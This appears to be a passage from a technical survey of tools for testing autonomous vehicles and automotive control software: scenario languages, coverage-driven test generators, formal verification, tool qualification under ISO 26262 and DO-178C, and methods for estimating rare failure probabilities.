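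Scenic's *Supported Simulators* page lists CARLA, LGSVL, Grand Theft Auto V, the robot simulator Webots, and X-Plane, whose interface comes with VerifAI. Scenic also includes a simple physics simulator for trying out programs. Scenic 3.1.0 adds the driving simulator MetaDrive and an experimental way to read sensor data from CARLA and MetaDrive. Scenic's developers have tested it with CARLA versions up to 0.9.16. LGSVL is a poor choice for a new project because LG stopped developing it in 2022.

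The *VAST* repository on GitHub connects Scenic to Autoware, another open-source driving system. The project is new and comes from outside the Scenic team. It has only two commits and no public paper yet.

### What the user gains and still has to do

S-TaLiRo and Breach take a range for each input, which suits a throttle or a brake. In the pedestrian example, the positions depend on the road and on one another. Choosing each coordinate independently from its own range would produce mostly useless scenes, with cars on sidewalks or pedestrians inside vehicles. Scenic expresses these relations directly. Programs that use only its general driving library can run in several simulators without changes. However, Scenic programs are not in OpenSCENARIO, the industry's standard scenario format, so a company that already has a scenario library may need to convert it.

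The user has to provide the simulator and connect the driving software to it. If Scenic doesn't support the simulator, someone must write a small library of the simulator's objects and a program that passes data between it and Scenic. Very narrow requirements can also slow Scenic down, because it may have to discard many scenes, or even complete simulations, before one meets them.

The probabilities need the most care because Scenic doesn't check them against real pedestrians. The ranges in the example, such as 8 to 20 meters, are invented, so they can't be used to estimate the probability of failure. The program also limits what the search can find. The pedestrian in the example never stops halfway across the road, so VerifAI won't test the hesitation that caused trouble for Apollo, however many times it runs the program.

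## Reactis, TestWeaver and Simulink Design Verifier: commercial tools for control software

A car also contains many smaller programs that don't process camera images, such as those that control the engine, transmission and brakes. Engineers often design these controllers as Simulink models, then convert them to C code. Three established commercial products look for faults in such controllers. Reactis generates tests that exercise as much of a model as possible and checks the model against rules the user has written. TestWeaver drives a simulated vehicle and searches for inputs and component faults that make the vehicle behave badly. Simulink Design Verifier analyzes the model mathematically, so it can sometimes prove that a failure is impossible.

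### What full coverage requires

Reactis and Design Verifier both generate tests to raise *structural coverage*, which is coverage of the model or code itself. Suppose a controller brakes when it has confirmed a pedestrian and she is close. This decision has two conditions, which gives four possible tests:

| Test | Confirmed | Close | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | on |
| 2 | no | yes | off |
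| 3 | yes | no | off |
| 4 | no | no | off |

*Decision coverage* requires the whole decision to be true in at least one test and false in another. *Condition coverage* requires the same of each condition. Tests 1 and 4 satisfy both criteria, but they would give the same results if the engineer had written "or" instead of "and".

*Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) also requires tests that show each condition changing the outcome on its own. Tests 1 and 2 do this for "confirmed", and tests 1 and 3 do it for "close", so MC/DC needs all three. If the model used "or" instead of "and", it would turn the brake on in tests 2 and 3, when the brake should be off. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, but 11 tests can be enough for MC/DC.

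The aviation software standard DO-178C requires full MC/DC for the most safety-critical components, and the car safety standard ISO 26262 later adopted the measure. *Two Decades of Industrializing Formal Verification*, by Cleaveland, Hansel and colleagues, reports that this created significant interest in MC/DC among carmakers and their suppliers who use Reactis. It also reports that critics find such coverage measures too weak.

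Timing failures show why. Suppose the controller confirms a pedestrian only after the detector has reported her in ten consecutive 0.1-second steps, and one missed detection resets the count. Tests 1, 2 and 3, each run for two seconds with constant inputs, achieve full MC/DC. If the tester checks only the final state of the brake, all three pass. But in test 1 the brake comes on about a second after the pedestrian appears, which is late enough for a collision in the earlier pedestrian example. If the detector misses her in every tenth step, the car never brakes. Full coverage doesn't require a test of that pattern, because coverage depends on which parts of the logic have run, not on how long a signal lasted.

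### Reactis: steering a simulation toward untested parts

Cleaveland and colleagues are the three founders of Reactive Systems, the company that makes Reactis, and its first engineer. They call their search method *guided simulation*. Reactis lists everything the chosen coverage measure requires, such as "confirmed is true" and "confirmed is false", and builds simulation runs step by step to reach these targets. At each step it can choose the inputs in two ways:

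- *Constraint solving* works backward from an untested target to a condition on the inputs, and asks Z3, a solver from Microsoft, for values that meet it. A solution is certain to reach the target, but in a large model even writing down the condition can be infeasible.
- *Random choice* is fast and works on any model that Reactis can simulate, but it may add no coverage.

Reactis also saves promising states and returns to them when a run stops adding coverage. In the braking example, if each random step had a 50% chance of a detection, ten detections in a row would occur on average once in 1,024 tries. A tool that has saved a state with a count of nine needs only one more detection.

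The company had hoped to use MathWorks' own simulation engine but couldn't store and restore states through it, so it wrote its own Simulink interpreter. Because Simulink has no independent definition of how its blocks behave, the company has had to find the special cases by trial and error. It also has to keep up with each new MathWorks release. Users should therefore replay important failures in Simulink itself, in case the interpreter behaves differently.

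Reactive Systems also planned to have users write requirements in temporal logic, as S-TaLiRo and Breach do, but dropped the idea because prospective customers didn't write such formulas. Users instead draw a *monitor*, a small Simulink model whose output is true or false. For the braking example, a monitor could measure how long the detector has reported a close pedestrian, and output false if the brake is still off after 0.5 seconds. Test 1 would then fail. As with other forms of testing, finding no violation doesn't prove that none exists.

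Engineers can also run the generated tests on the finished code and compare its outputs with the model's. This finds places where the code differs from the model, but misses mistakes present in both.

In their first industrial trial, which predates Reactis, the founders translated a carmaker's powertrain model by hand into the input language of Salsa, a research tool. Salsa found logic that could never run and several violations of the carmaker's modeling rules, although the model had passed a thorough manual review. The trial is evidence for automated analysis, but not for Reactis. Cleaveland and colleagues report that Reactis has customers in more than 20 countries, most of them in the car industry, but give no figures for the coverage it reaches or the faults it finds. The claim that random inputs give poor coverage also comes from the vendor, in Reactive Systems' *An Overview of Reactis*.

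Reactive Systems still owns and develops Reactis. Version V2025.2, which Reactive Systems (2025) announced in December 2025, supports MATLAB R2015b to R2025b. MathWorks has since released R2026b, so teams using it would need to check whether a later version of Reactis supports it. Measuring coverage inside C code or MATLAB code embedded in a model requires separately licensed add-ons.

### TestWeaver: playing against the vehicle

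TestWeaver tests the controller together with a simulated vehicle. The Berlin company QTronic developed it, and it now belongs to Synopsys, a large supplier of chip design software. Junghanns, Mauss and Tatar compared the method to chess in their 2008 paper *TestWeaver*. The tool makes a move, such as pressing the accelerator, the simulated vehicle responds, and the tool wins if it brings the system into a state that violates the specification.

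The user defines the rules by adding small pieces of code to the simulation. *Choosers* let TestWeaver set an input, such as a pedal position, to one of a few ranges. They can also trigger faults, such as a valve that sticks open. *Reporters* sort an output into ranges and give each a severity, so a clutch temperature might be "ok", "hot" or "damaged". The user can rule out some combinations, such as pressing both pedals at once, and limit the number of faults per run, typically to two.

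TestWeaver's search is meant to reach new combinations of ranges and to make bad runs worse. Jenkins' *TestWeaver*, the page for a plugin that runs the tool automatically, describes the second goal as worsening a poor scenario until a bug or design flaw appears. This resembles minimizing robustness, except that the user defines the quality indicators by hand.

Good indicators often compare the controller's estimate of the hardware's state with the simulated hardware. For instance, when the car isn't shifting, the controller's estimate of the current gear should match the gear in the transmission model. Subtler indicators take a lot of tuning and can raise false alarms, so Junghanns and colleagues prescribe a detailed manual review after every experiment.

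Daimler used TestWeaver to test the control software of a seven-speed sports transmission, as Rink, Chrisofakis and Tatar describe in *Automating Test of Control Software* (2009). The team ran the original C code with a vehicle model that matched measurements to within 10%. TestWeaver controlled the starter, both pedals, the gear lever, the drive program, the road slope, the oil temperature and the component faults. A typical test consisted of 1,100 maneuvers of 50 seconds each, or about 15 hours of driving, and reached 235,000 different system states.

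Those figures measure how much TestWeaver tested, not how well it finds faults. The article doesn't give the number of faults found or compare the tool with random inputs. The number of states also depends on how finely the user divides each signal, so splitting the ranges in half would increase it. Tatar was also the managing director of QTronic, which developed TestWeaver.

Zeng, Liu and Belmon tested the transmission controller of a Chinese minivan in 2018, as they describe in *Automated Test of CVT Control Software, Using FMI and Modelica Models*. TestWeaver simulated a short circuit in a solenoid, one of the electromagnets that operate the hydraulic valves. In several runs the controller failed to react properly, which could have led to a loss of control over the transmission ratio. Zeng and colleagues say they found many problems that would have been hard to find in a real vehicle,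 but they don't say how many.

Building the vehicle model reportedly took about six weeks, and debugging it and checking it against about 20 real driving situations took another four. According to *TestWeaver*, an entry in the product directory of the automotive standards body ASAM, the tool checks a typical control unit within 24 hours on a standard PC. This is a vendor's claim, and it assumes that the simulation model already exists.

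It is unclear how committed Synopsys is to TestWeaver. Synopsys still listed it as a product in late 2025, but the company's current page for carmakers, *Drive Success for Software-Defined Vehicles*, omits it and lists Silver, TPT, Saber and Automotive VDK as the tools for testing control software. TestWeaver's Jenkins plugin was last released in April 2020. Before planning a project around TestWeaver, a buyer should ask Synopsys which version is current and how long the product will be supported. The edition also matters, because TestWeaver LIGHT can't generate tests and runs only those the user has written.

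### Simulink Design Verifier: solving for the failure

MathWorks launched Design Verifier in 2007 with a mathematical engine from the Swedish company Prover Technology, as Computable's *The MathWorks introduceert Simulink Design Verifier* (2007) reported. In version 2.0, MathWorks (2011) added error detection from Polyspace, its code analysis product.

Design Verifier treats the inputs as unknowns. In the braking example, the count at each step depends on the previous count and on whether the detector reports the pedestrian. The tool can turn these relations into logical formulas and search for inputs that violate a requirement, such as "the brake is on within 0.5 seconds". Here it would find that steady detections are enough to violate the requirement. The user gets this input as a test case and can replay it in Simulink. If the tool can show that no input violates the requirement, it has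 proved the requirement for the model, but the analysis can also end without either result.

The tool also looks for things that would be errors in any model. MathWorks' *Simulink Design Verifier* lists integer overflow, division by zero, array access violations and logic that can never run. Suppose the braking controller stores its count in eight bits, so the count wraps around to zero after 255. After 25.6 seconds of steady detections, the car would release the brake in front of the pedestrian. A formal analysis can find this error, but tests that last two seconds can't, however high their coverage.

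Design Verifier's proofs apply to a simplified model. According to MathWorks' *Approximations During Model Analysis*, the tool converts some floating-point numbers, the rounded decimals that computers normally use, into exact fractions. It then ignores rounding errors and limits on number size, and it simplifies some lookup tables and loops. A generated test may therefore just miss the threshold it was meant to cross. The user can detect this by running the test, but cannot check a proof this way. Design Verifier lists every approximation in its report and marks some results as valid only "under approximation". In an example from MathWorks' *Understanding Result Approximations*, the constants 1/3 and 2/3 are enough to leave a question undecided.

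Many models also need changes before Design Verifier can analyze them. MathWorks' *Unsupported Simulink Blocks in Analysis* lists all but one of the blocks in Simulink's library for continuous-time systems as unsupported. Engineers typically use these blocks to model physics, such as the motion of a car. Design Verifier tries to replace any block it can't analyze with a placeholder that doesn't model what the block does. It therefore suits analysis of the controller on its own, while TestWeaver and S-TaLiRo can test the controller and the vehicle together.

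Design Verifier is part of MathWorks' current release. The *R2026b Release Highlights* says the tool can now spread its analysis over several processor cores and gives more precise results for models with floating-point numbers and complex math functions, but it includes no figures for either improvement. In 2024, MathWorks' *Logical Operations* said the tool couldn't handle multiplication of two floating-point variables. Users whose models depend on such calculations should test whether R2026b can.

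### What the vendors disclose

Reactive Systems discloses the most about its search, including both ways of choosing inputs and the solver, but only outlines its heuristics. Synopsys discloses much less. Its datasheet *TestWeaver* (2019) refers to "self-learning algorithms" without saying what they learn or how. MathWorks documents in detail the simplifications its analysis makes, which helps a user judge a particular result.

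These descriptions don't show which tool finds more faults. A company can compare the tools by planting known faults in its own models, such as an "or" in place of an "and" or a counter that is too small, and counting how many each tool finds in the same computing time. The comparison should also include random inputs and the hours engineers spend on setup.

### Tool qualification

A testing tool with a bug may miss a dangerous fault, so safety standards require a company to justify its trust in a tool before relying on the output. This process is called *tool qualification*.

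Under ISO 26262, whether a tool needs qualification depends on whether a malfunction could introduce or fail to detect an error in a safety-related product, and on how likely the team is to notice the malfunction. These factors determine a tool confidence level from 1 to 3, and level 1 requires no qualification. At levels 2 and 3, the company can qualify the tool with evidence from earlier use, an assessment of how the vendor developed it, validation tests, or proof that the vendor followed a safety standard. For the most dangerous functions, ISO 26262 favors the last two methods.

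The same product can have different levels depending on how a team uses it. If Design Verifier generates tests and a separate tool measures their coverage, the team will notice a missing test. But a wrong proof may go unnoticed if the team skips testing because Design Verifier has proved a requirement.

In aviation, DO-178C determines when a tool needs qualification, and DO-330 describes how to qualify it. A tool needs qualification if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody checks its output. The strictest of the five qualification levels, level 1, is for tools that could introduce an error into the most critical flight software. A tool that can miss errors but not introduce them is usually level 5, the least strict. It moves up to level 4 if the team also uses its results to justify skipping other work on software in the two most critical classes.

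The user must document which of the tool's functions the project relies on and in what environment, then show that the installed version performs them correctly. Vendors sell kits with document templates and test cases for this. MathWorks offers the DO Qualification Kit for aviation and the IEC Certification Kit for cars and industrial systems. In R2026b, the IEC kit added guidance on using AI-assisted engineering in safety-critical work, certified by the German testing organization TÜV SÜD.

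Users still need to check the documents in a kit. MathWorks' *Bug Fixes in R2026b Prerelease* lists a correction to "incomplete and ambiguous statements" in the requirements document for its coverage tool. Buyers of any of the three products should confirm that the vendor's evidence covers the exact version and functions they plan to use.

Qualification also does not show whether the tests are good enough. A qualified coverage tool would correctly report 100% coverage for the three braking tests that miss the delay.

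### Limits for autonomous systems

Structural coverage means little for a neural network. The network stores what it has learned in its numerical weights, while the code that runs it performs much the same calculations for every image. A single picture can exercise nearly all of that code, so full coverage doesn't show that the network can recognize a pedestrian at night.

The size of neural networks limits formal analysis. MathWorks software can convert some networks into Simulink blocks, but the company recommends this for networks with few learned parameters. Even then, Design Verifier may not be able to analyze the result. In a common type of network, each neuron either passes on a signal or blocks it, so 100 neurons can have up to 2^100 combinations of these two states.

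Camera input is a problem for Reactis and Design Verifier because they choose a value for each input. If the inputs are pixels, random values produce noise, and a solver may find a picture that no camera would take. TestWeaver can avoid this by connecting to driving simulators such as CarMaker and VTD and varying the scene instead of the pixels. Synopsys' datasheet says large-coverage testing of this kind "seems to be the only conceivable approach" for automated driving, but it includes no data from such a test.

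Traffic also has too many combinations of inputs for TestWeaver to cover. Eight inputs with five ranges each have 390,625 combinations at any one moment, and a long experiment could cover most of them. With 20 inputs, enough for a few cars and pedestrians, there are about 95 trillion.

The three products are more useful for the conventional logic around a neural network, such as the rules for when to brake or how to respond to a broken sensor. The tester can leave out the camera and treat "pedestrian detected" as an input that may be right or wrong. A monitor for late braking could then expose the fault in the example, where a missed detection at every tenth step keeps the car from ever braking. None of the three tools is designed to estimate how often the real detector produces that pattern.

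## TrustworthySearch, Part-X and Valgo: estimating how often a system fails

A monitor can show that a controller brakes too late, but a regulator or an insurer also needs to know how often that will happen. When failures are rare, random simulation needs a very large number of runs to estimate their frequency.

In the earlier pedestrian example, the detection delay follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.2 seconds. If the car drives more slowly, so that it hits the pedestrian only when the delay is at least 3 seconds instead of 1, the failure probability falls from 0.7% to exp(−15), about 3 in 10 million.

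Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, give a formula for the number of random runs, N, needed to estimate a probability p with a relative error of ε:

N ≈ (1 − p) / (p × ε²)

Estimating how often the car fails with a relative error of 10% takes about 327 million runs. The truck simulations by Warner and colleagues took about 26 hours for 2,000 runs. At that speed, 327 million runs would take about 485 years.

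### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws disturbances from a different distribution q, the *proposal*, instead of the disturbance model p. To correct for this, each failing run counts with a weight of p(x)/q(x):

P(failure) ≈ (1/N) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all failing runs

For the car, a suitable proposal is an exponential distribution with a mean of 3 seconds. About 37% of the delays it produces are long enough to cause a collision. A collision at exactly 3 seconds gets a weight of about 0.0000125. The weight at 4 seconds is about 106 times smaller because such a long delay is much rarer in reality. With this proposal, about 2,000 runs are enough for a relative error of 10%, which takes 26 hours at the truck simulator's speed.

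The proposal does not have to be chosen precisely in this example. A mean of 1 second would require about 5,500 runs, and a mean of 30 seconds about 8,200. The choice matters much more when a run has many disturbances, because the weights of the individual time steps multiply. If a poor match at each step increases the required number of runs by a factor of 1.2, then 50 steps increase it by a factor of about 9,100. A proposal can also miss one kind of failure almost entirely. The estimate will then usually be too low, and nothing in the results will reveal the mistake.

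The cross-entropy method searches for a good proposal automatically. Corso and colleagues describe a version that handles rare failures by starting with an easier target. Each round draws samples from the current proposal, keeps those closest to failure (often 1% to 20% of them) and fits the next proposal to them, using the weights. In the pedestrian example, keeping the longest 10% of delays would produce a nearly ideal proposal in three rounds if each had plenty of samples. The mean delay would move from 0.2 seconds to about 0.66, then 1.7 and then 3.2.

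Another shortcut is available when a system has learned its behavior, because its earlier versions fail more often than the finished one but in related ways. Corso and colleagues describe a method that uses those earlier failures to learn where the finished version is likely to fail, and concentrates the sampling there.

### Adaptive multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting doesn't require the user to choose a family of proposals. It breaks one very small probability into several larger ones, each of which is easy to estimate. The adaptive version works as follows:

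1. Draw a set of disturbances from the disturbance model, run the simulations and rank them by a safety score, such as the smallest distance to another car.
2. Discard a fixed share of the runs, starting with the safest. The score at the cutoff becomes the new level, and the method records the share of runs beyond it.
3. Replace the discarded runs with copies of the remaining ones.
4. Make small random changes to the copies and simulate them again. Reject any change that makes a run safer than the current level. The rule for accepting changes (Markov chain Monte Carlo) also keeps the copies in line with the disturbance model.
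5. Repeat until the level reaches the failure threshold, then multiply the recorded shares.

For the car, suppose the method keeps the 10% of runs with the longest delays in each round. One in ten delays is longer than 0.46 seconds, and one in ten of those is longer than 0.92 seconds. After six rounds, the level is 2.76 seconds, and about 31% of the delays beyond it are longer than 3 seconds. The probability of a delay longer than 3 seconds is therefore 0.1⁶ × 0.31, or about 3 in 10 million.

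With independent samples, splitting would take about 5,600 runs at each of seven levels, or 39,000 in total. It takes more in practice because the copies resemble one another. This is far more than the 2,000 runs needed with a well-chosen proposal, but far fewer than the 327 million needed with random sampling. The advantage over random sampling grows as failures become rarer. If failures were a million times rarer, random sampling would need a million times as many runs, while splitting would need only six more levels.

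Splitting depends on a score that changes gradually as a run gets closer to failure. It can also miss a kind of failure if none of the early runs leads toward it, since all later runs are modified copies of the early ones.

### TrustworthySearch API and the openpilot test

The company Trustworthy AI made TrustworthySearch API, the only tool in the 2021 survey that estimated failure probability. A paper by Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, who worked there, describes the company's approach. Adaptive multilevel splitting first finds a varied set of failures. A *normalizing flow*, a neural network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one, then learns to generate similar failures. The network can calculate the probability density of everything it generates, so it can serve as the proposal for importance sampling. The method treats the system under test as a black box and needs only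 one number from each simulation.

The team tested openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from Comma AI, in CARLA. The car shared about a kilometer of highway with five others. The disturbances were the weather, the starting positions and speeds, and the behavior of the other cars. Each simulation lasted up to 10 seconds and was scored by its shortest *time to collision*, the time until two vehicles would collide if they continued as they were. A run counted as a failure if this score fell below 0.1 seconds.

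About 1 in 10,000 simulations failed. At an average speed of roughly 20 meters per second, that is one failure every 1,250 miles. Splitting alone reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of up to 10 compared with random sampling, but random sampling was more efficient for events more common than about 1 in 1,000. Adding the normalizing flow reduced the variance for dangerous events by a factor of about 100 compared with random sampling that used the same total number of runs.

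The team checked its estimates against about 160,000 random simulations. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, these would contain only about 16 failures, so the rate measured from them has a standard error of about 25% of its value.

The failures fell into four groups, one for each combination of weather (direct sunlight or rain) and difference in speed between the cars (low or high). In one collision, the sun blinded the camera, and the vision software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planning software didn't account for this uncertainty and accelerated into the car, a problem that testing either program alone would have missed.

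The rate of one failure per 1,250 miles comes from simulation and is not openpilot's accident rate on real roads. The 0.1-second threshold counts extreme near misses as failures, as well as collisions. Most cars with openpilot used radar to detect other vehicles, but CARLA had no radar model, so a real car might have avoided some of the collisions. The simulation also left out the system that checks whether the driver is paying attention. The openpilot software dates from 2019, so the figure is of little use for judging current versions.

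The Org's profile of co-founder Aman Sinha says that Waymo acquired Trustworthy AI in 2021 and that Sinha has worked at Waymo since July of that year. A profile is weaker evidence than an announcement by either company. It is unclear whether anyone outside Waymo can still buy TrustworthySearch. A company looking for a commercial replacement could ask Ansys whether its reliability software, optiSLang, has produced comparable estimates for a complete driving system.

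### Bayesian safety validation

Multilevel splitting requires a score, but some systems only pass or fail. A runway detector, for example, either finds the runway in a picture or misses it. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* presents a method for such systems that fits a surrogate model, which predicts the probability of failure for every input and the uncertainty of that prediction. The surrogate is a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that estimates values between known points, with more uncertainty farther from them.

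In each round, the method chooses three new tests for different purposes:

- To explore, it picks an input where the surrogate is very uncertain.
- To refine the boundary between passing and failing, it picks an input where the predicted probability of failure is close to 50%.
- To study likely failures, it draws an input from the predicted failure region, in proportion to the disturbance model.

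The exploration and boundary tests favor likely inputs at first and gradually spread to unlikely ones. After the last round, the method estimates the failure probability from the surrogate, which can evaluate hundreds of thousands of inputs quickly.

The team first tested the method on three artificial problems with two inputs and a known failure probability. After 999 tests, the estimates were off by 0.7%, 0.7% and 0.1%. When the team fitted the same surrogate to uniformly random tests, the errors were 26%, 17% and 5%. On the third problem, a simple grid of tests did almost as well as the new method, with an error of 0.3%.

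The team then tested a neural network that detects runways for Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft. The flight simulator X-Plane generated the pictures. The two inputs were the angle of descent, from 1 to 7 degrees, and the distance to the runway, from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. In the disturbance model, the angle followed a normal distribution with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5, and short distances were more likely than long ones.

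The detector missed the runway in 571 of the 999 tests, and the estimated failure probability was 0.58%. The estimate settled after a little over 400 tests. Random sampling would have produced about six failures in 999 tests, and would need about 17,000 tests to reach a relative error of 10%. The detector's true failure probability is unknown, so the evidence for the method's accuracy comes from the artificial problems.

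The 0.58% is a probability per picture and doesn't translate directly into a probability per landing, because a camera takes many pictures during an approach. One miss may matter little if the detector finds the runway in the next picture, but the risk is much greater if low sun or an unusual angle makes the detector miss many in a row.

Adding more inputs, such as weather, time of day and the aircraft's roll angle, would make the test more realistic but harder. For two inputs, the method evaluated the surrogate on a grid of 500 by 500 points. A grid with the same resolution for six inputs would have about 16 quadrillion points, so the team recommends other sampling methods for larger problems. Fitting the surrogate also becomes slow as the number of tests increases, because the computing time grows with the cube of that number.

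The method is available as free Julia software. The user writes code that turns a list of numbers into an input and reports whether the system failed. The user also supplies a probability distribution for each number. According to the paper's June 2024 version, the work was supplementing the FAA's certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft. That doesn't mean the FAA had accepted the estimate as proof of safety. Xwing funded the research, and two of the four authors worked there.

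### Part-X: how much of the input space fails

*Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) addresses what an engineer can conclude when a search finds no failure, a question most falsification tools leave open. Part-X divides the input space into boxes and fits a separate Gaussian process to the robustness values in each. It labels a box safe if even a pessimistic prediction is positive everywhere in it, and failing if even an optimistic prediction is negative everywhere. It cuts undecided boxes in half and tests them again. It also runs some further tests in labeled boxes, which can lose their label. Part-X produces a map of where the system fails and an estimate of the share of the input space where it fails.

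The team tested Part-X on the ground-collision avoidance system of an F-16, varying the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw. When the aircraft started at 2,300 feet, Part-X estimated that it would hit the ground from 0.0687% of the initial orientations, with a 95% interval from 0.0671% to 0.0702%. Random sampling gave 0.0679%, but its interval was about eight times as wide. Both methods used 250,000 simulations in total, which Part-X divided into 50 runs of 5,000.

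Part-X was also better at finding the rarest failures. From 2,338.4 feet, it found a crash in 4 of its 50 runs, while random sampling found none. From 2,338.5 feet, neither method found a crash, but Part-X still estimated that about 3 in a million starting positions would lead to a failure, with an interval from 0 to about 9 in a million. An engineer could use this estimate to decide whether to keep testing.

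The share of the input space that leads to failure equals the failure probability only if all inputs are equally likely. In the pedestrian example, if the engineer allows delays from 0 to 10 seconds, 70% of that range leads to a collision, although the failure probability is about 3 in 10 million. Pedrielli and colleagues also describe the share as the probability that a failing input exists, which is a different quantity. Once Part-X finds one counterexample, that probability is 1, even if failing inputs fill only a millionth of the space.

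### Part-X's bounds in the competition

In the 2026 ARCH-COMP competition, Part-X was the only tool to report probabilistic guarantees, given as lower and upper bounds on the failing share at 95% confidence. As a rough check on these bounds, the last column of the table gives the number of violations that random sampling found divided by the number of simulations it used. All figures are for the fixed version of the problems and come from Khandait and colleagues.

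| Requirement | Part-X: successful runs | Part-X: bounds on failing share | Random sampling: failing share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission: stay in second gear for 2.5 s after shifting into it | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 | about 1.3% |
| Five cars: every gap above 7.5 for 50 s | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 | about 0.07% |
| Five cars: gap between the last two regularly reaches 8 and stays there for 5 s | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0 | none in 15,000 |
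| Transmission: speed below 120 for 20 s | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0.056% | none in 15,000 |
| Transmission: engine below 4,750 rpm for 10 s | 10 of 10 | 11.6% to 27.7% | about 5% |
| Transmission: engine and car speed combined (limit of 50) | 10 of 10 | 3.4% to 19.7% | about 0.2% |

In the first two rows, Part-X found a counterexample in every run, yet its upper bound is zero. The upper bound is also zero for the free version of the second requirement, where Part-X found a counterexample in nine of ten runs. Rounding doesn't explain the zeros, because the results use scientific notation, in which even one in a trillion would appear as a positive number.

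Khandait and colleagues chose not to analyze these results in depth, but the 2021 paper suggests a likely explanation. In that paper, Part-X calculates the failing share from its Gaussian processes, not from the counterexamples, and the confidence bounds from the variation between repeated runs. A Gaussian process passes through its data, so it predicts failure right next to each counterexample. But a test of the five cars consists of 40 numbers, and in a 40-dimensional space that neighborhood can be too small to affect the estimate. If all ten runs estimate a share of zero, they don't vary, so both bounds are zero.

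Bounds of this kind show how well the runs agree, but all the runs can be wrong in the same way. Such a shared error could also explain the last two rows, where even the lower bound is well above the share estimated from random sampling. Pedrielli and colleagues prove limits on how much of the space Part-X can label wrongly, but the proofs assume that each Gaussian process has the right settings and fits its data well.

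The third row matters most for safety because Part-X found no violation and gave an upper bound of zero, which an engineer could take as evidence that the system meets the requirement. But CRLFal and ForeSee each found violations in eight of ten runs. Part-X's bounds agreed well with random sampling for the three inputs of the F-16, but the competition results are a reason not to rely on them for problems with dozens of inputs.

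### The dispute over disturbance models

The main objection to failure probabilities is that nobody knows the true disturbance model. The tools' developers accept this. Norden and colleagues write that their estimates are biased if the traffic model is wrong, and *Bayesian Safety Validation* says that its estimate depends largely on the choice of model.

Rare failures make the problem worse. If the car's mean detection delay is 0.22 seconds instead of 0.2, the failure probability rises from about 1 in 3.3 million to 1 in 840,000. If it is 0.18 seconds, the probability falls to 1 in 17 million. A 10% error in one measured number can change the estimated probability by a factor of four or five. Importance sampling makes the calculation more precise but doesn't correct errors in the model.

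The shape of the distribution can matter even more than its mean. Suppose that in one of every 100,000 encounters, a loose cable stops the sensor from detecting anything for several seconds. This fault alone would make collisions about 30 times as frequent as the exponential model predicts. A thousand recorded encounters would probably not include this fault. If a company had recorded enough encounters to measure the frequency of 3-second delays directly, it would have little need for the simulation.

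The model can be learned from data. Norden and colleagues used a model of driver behavior that earlier research had validated against highway recordings, and the runway team suggests using past flight data. Recordings are good evidence about common behavior, but the most dangerous behavior is usually too rare to appear in them. Recordings can still reveal a bad model early. If the exponential model is right, 10% of delays exceed 0.46 seconds and 1% exceed 0.92 seconds, and a few thousand recordings are enough to check both figures. It would still be an assumption that the model holds for delays as long as 3 seconds.

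Engineers can also calculate the failure probability for several disturbance models. With importance sampling, they can reuse the same simulations, because a different disturbance model changes only the weights and not the outcomes. The 2,000 runs for the car would also give the failure probability for a mean delay of 0.25 seconds, with an error of about 9%. A range of results from several plausible models represents the uncertainty better than a single number, and it shows which measurements would reduce that uncertainty most.

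The model can be less accurate when it is used to compare two versions of the same software, because its errors affect both versions and may cancel out. But if the old version fails mainly in rain and the new one in low sun, the errors may not cancel out, because which version looks safer depends on how often the model produces each kind of weather.

Avoiding a disturbance model doesn't solve the problem. Part-X's failing share treats all inputs as equally likely, which is usually less realistic than a model based on data. Norden and colleagues point out that their search still finds dangerous situations when the traffic model is wrong, but an ordinary falsification tool can do the same.

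The objection therefore rules out treating a figure such as 3 in 10 million as a measured fact. It is a much weaker argument against using the estimate to compare designs, find the assumptions that matter most, or show that a system is clearly not safe enough. For example, if openpilot's simulated rate of one failure per 1,250 miles were ten times too high, the true rate would still be one failure per 12,500 miles.

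### Valgo: estimates for insurers

Insurers normally set prices from past claims. According to *Valgo*, a profile on the website of the startup investor Y Combinator, car insurers can draw on more than 30 billion claims records, while almost none exist for autonomous trucks and robots. Valgo, founded in 2025, aims to fill this gap with simulation. It is building probabilistic models of routes, tasks and environments, which it uses to estimate financial losses.

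Two of Valgo's three founders worked on the research behind the tools in this field. Robert Moss, the chief executive, is the lead author of the paper on Bayesian safety validation. Sydney Katz, the chief technology officer, is a coauthor of the textbook *Algorithms for Validation*. The third founder, Jon Qian, is an actuary.

An insurer needs to know both how often a system fails and how much each failure costs. If a truck had one collision per million miles and the average collision cost $200,000, the expected loss would be 20 cents per mile. Two systems with the same collision rate can have very different losses, because some collisions are worse than others. In the openpilot test, some were glancing blows and others were violent impacts. The simulation therefore has to model how hard the vehicles hit, and someone has to estimate the resulting repair bills, injuries and legal claims.

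If the disturbance model is wrong, the price will be wrong too. If the true collision rate were five times the estimate, the truck's expected loss would be a dollar per mile. An insurer can partly protect itself by charging more when the estimate is uncertain and adjusting the price as claims come in. A regulator can do less to guard against such errors because it must decide whether to approve a system before there is much experience with it.

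Valgo's public description doesn't name the company's algorithms or include any results. The company had three people when it joined Y Combinator's winter 2026 program. An insurer considering Valgo's estimates could ask it to predict losses for vehicles that already have a claims history, such as human-driven trucks, and compare the predictions with the actual losses.

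## Foretellix: measuring how much of the scenario space has been tested

Foretellix, an Israeli company, sells Foretify, software that tracks which driving situations a team has tested. This is simpler than estimating the probability of failure, which depends on a disturbance model, and nobody knows the true one. Foretify generates scenarios, runs them in a simulator, counts how many of the planned combinations of conditions came up, and records which runs failed.

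### A method from chip design

Foretellix says its founders worked in chip verification and adapted that field's methods to vehicles. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, about 18 billion billion, so engineers can't try them all. In *coverage-driven verification*, they list in advance the kinds of input that matter, such as zero or the largest possible number. A generator produces random inputs within limits they set, and a tool records which kinds have come up. The engineers then aim more tests at the kinds still missing.

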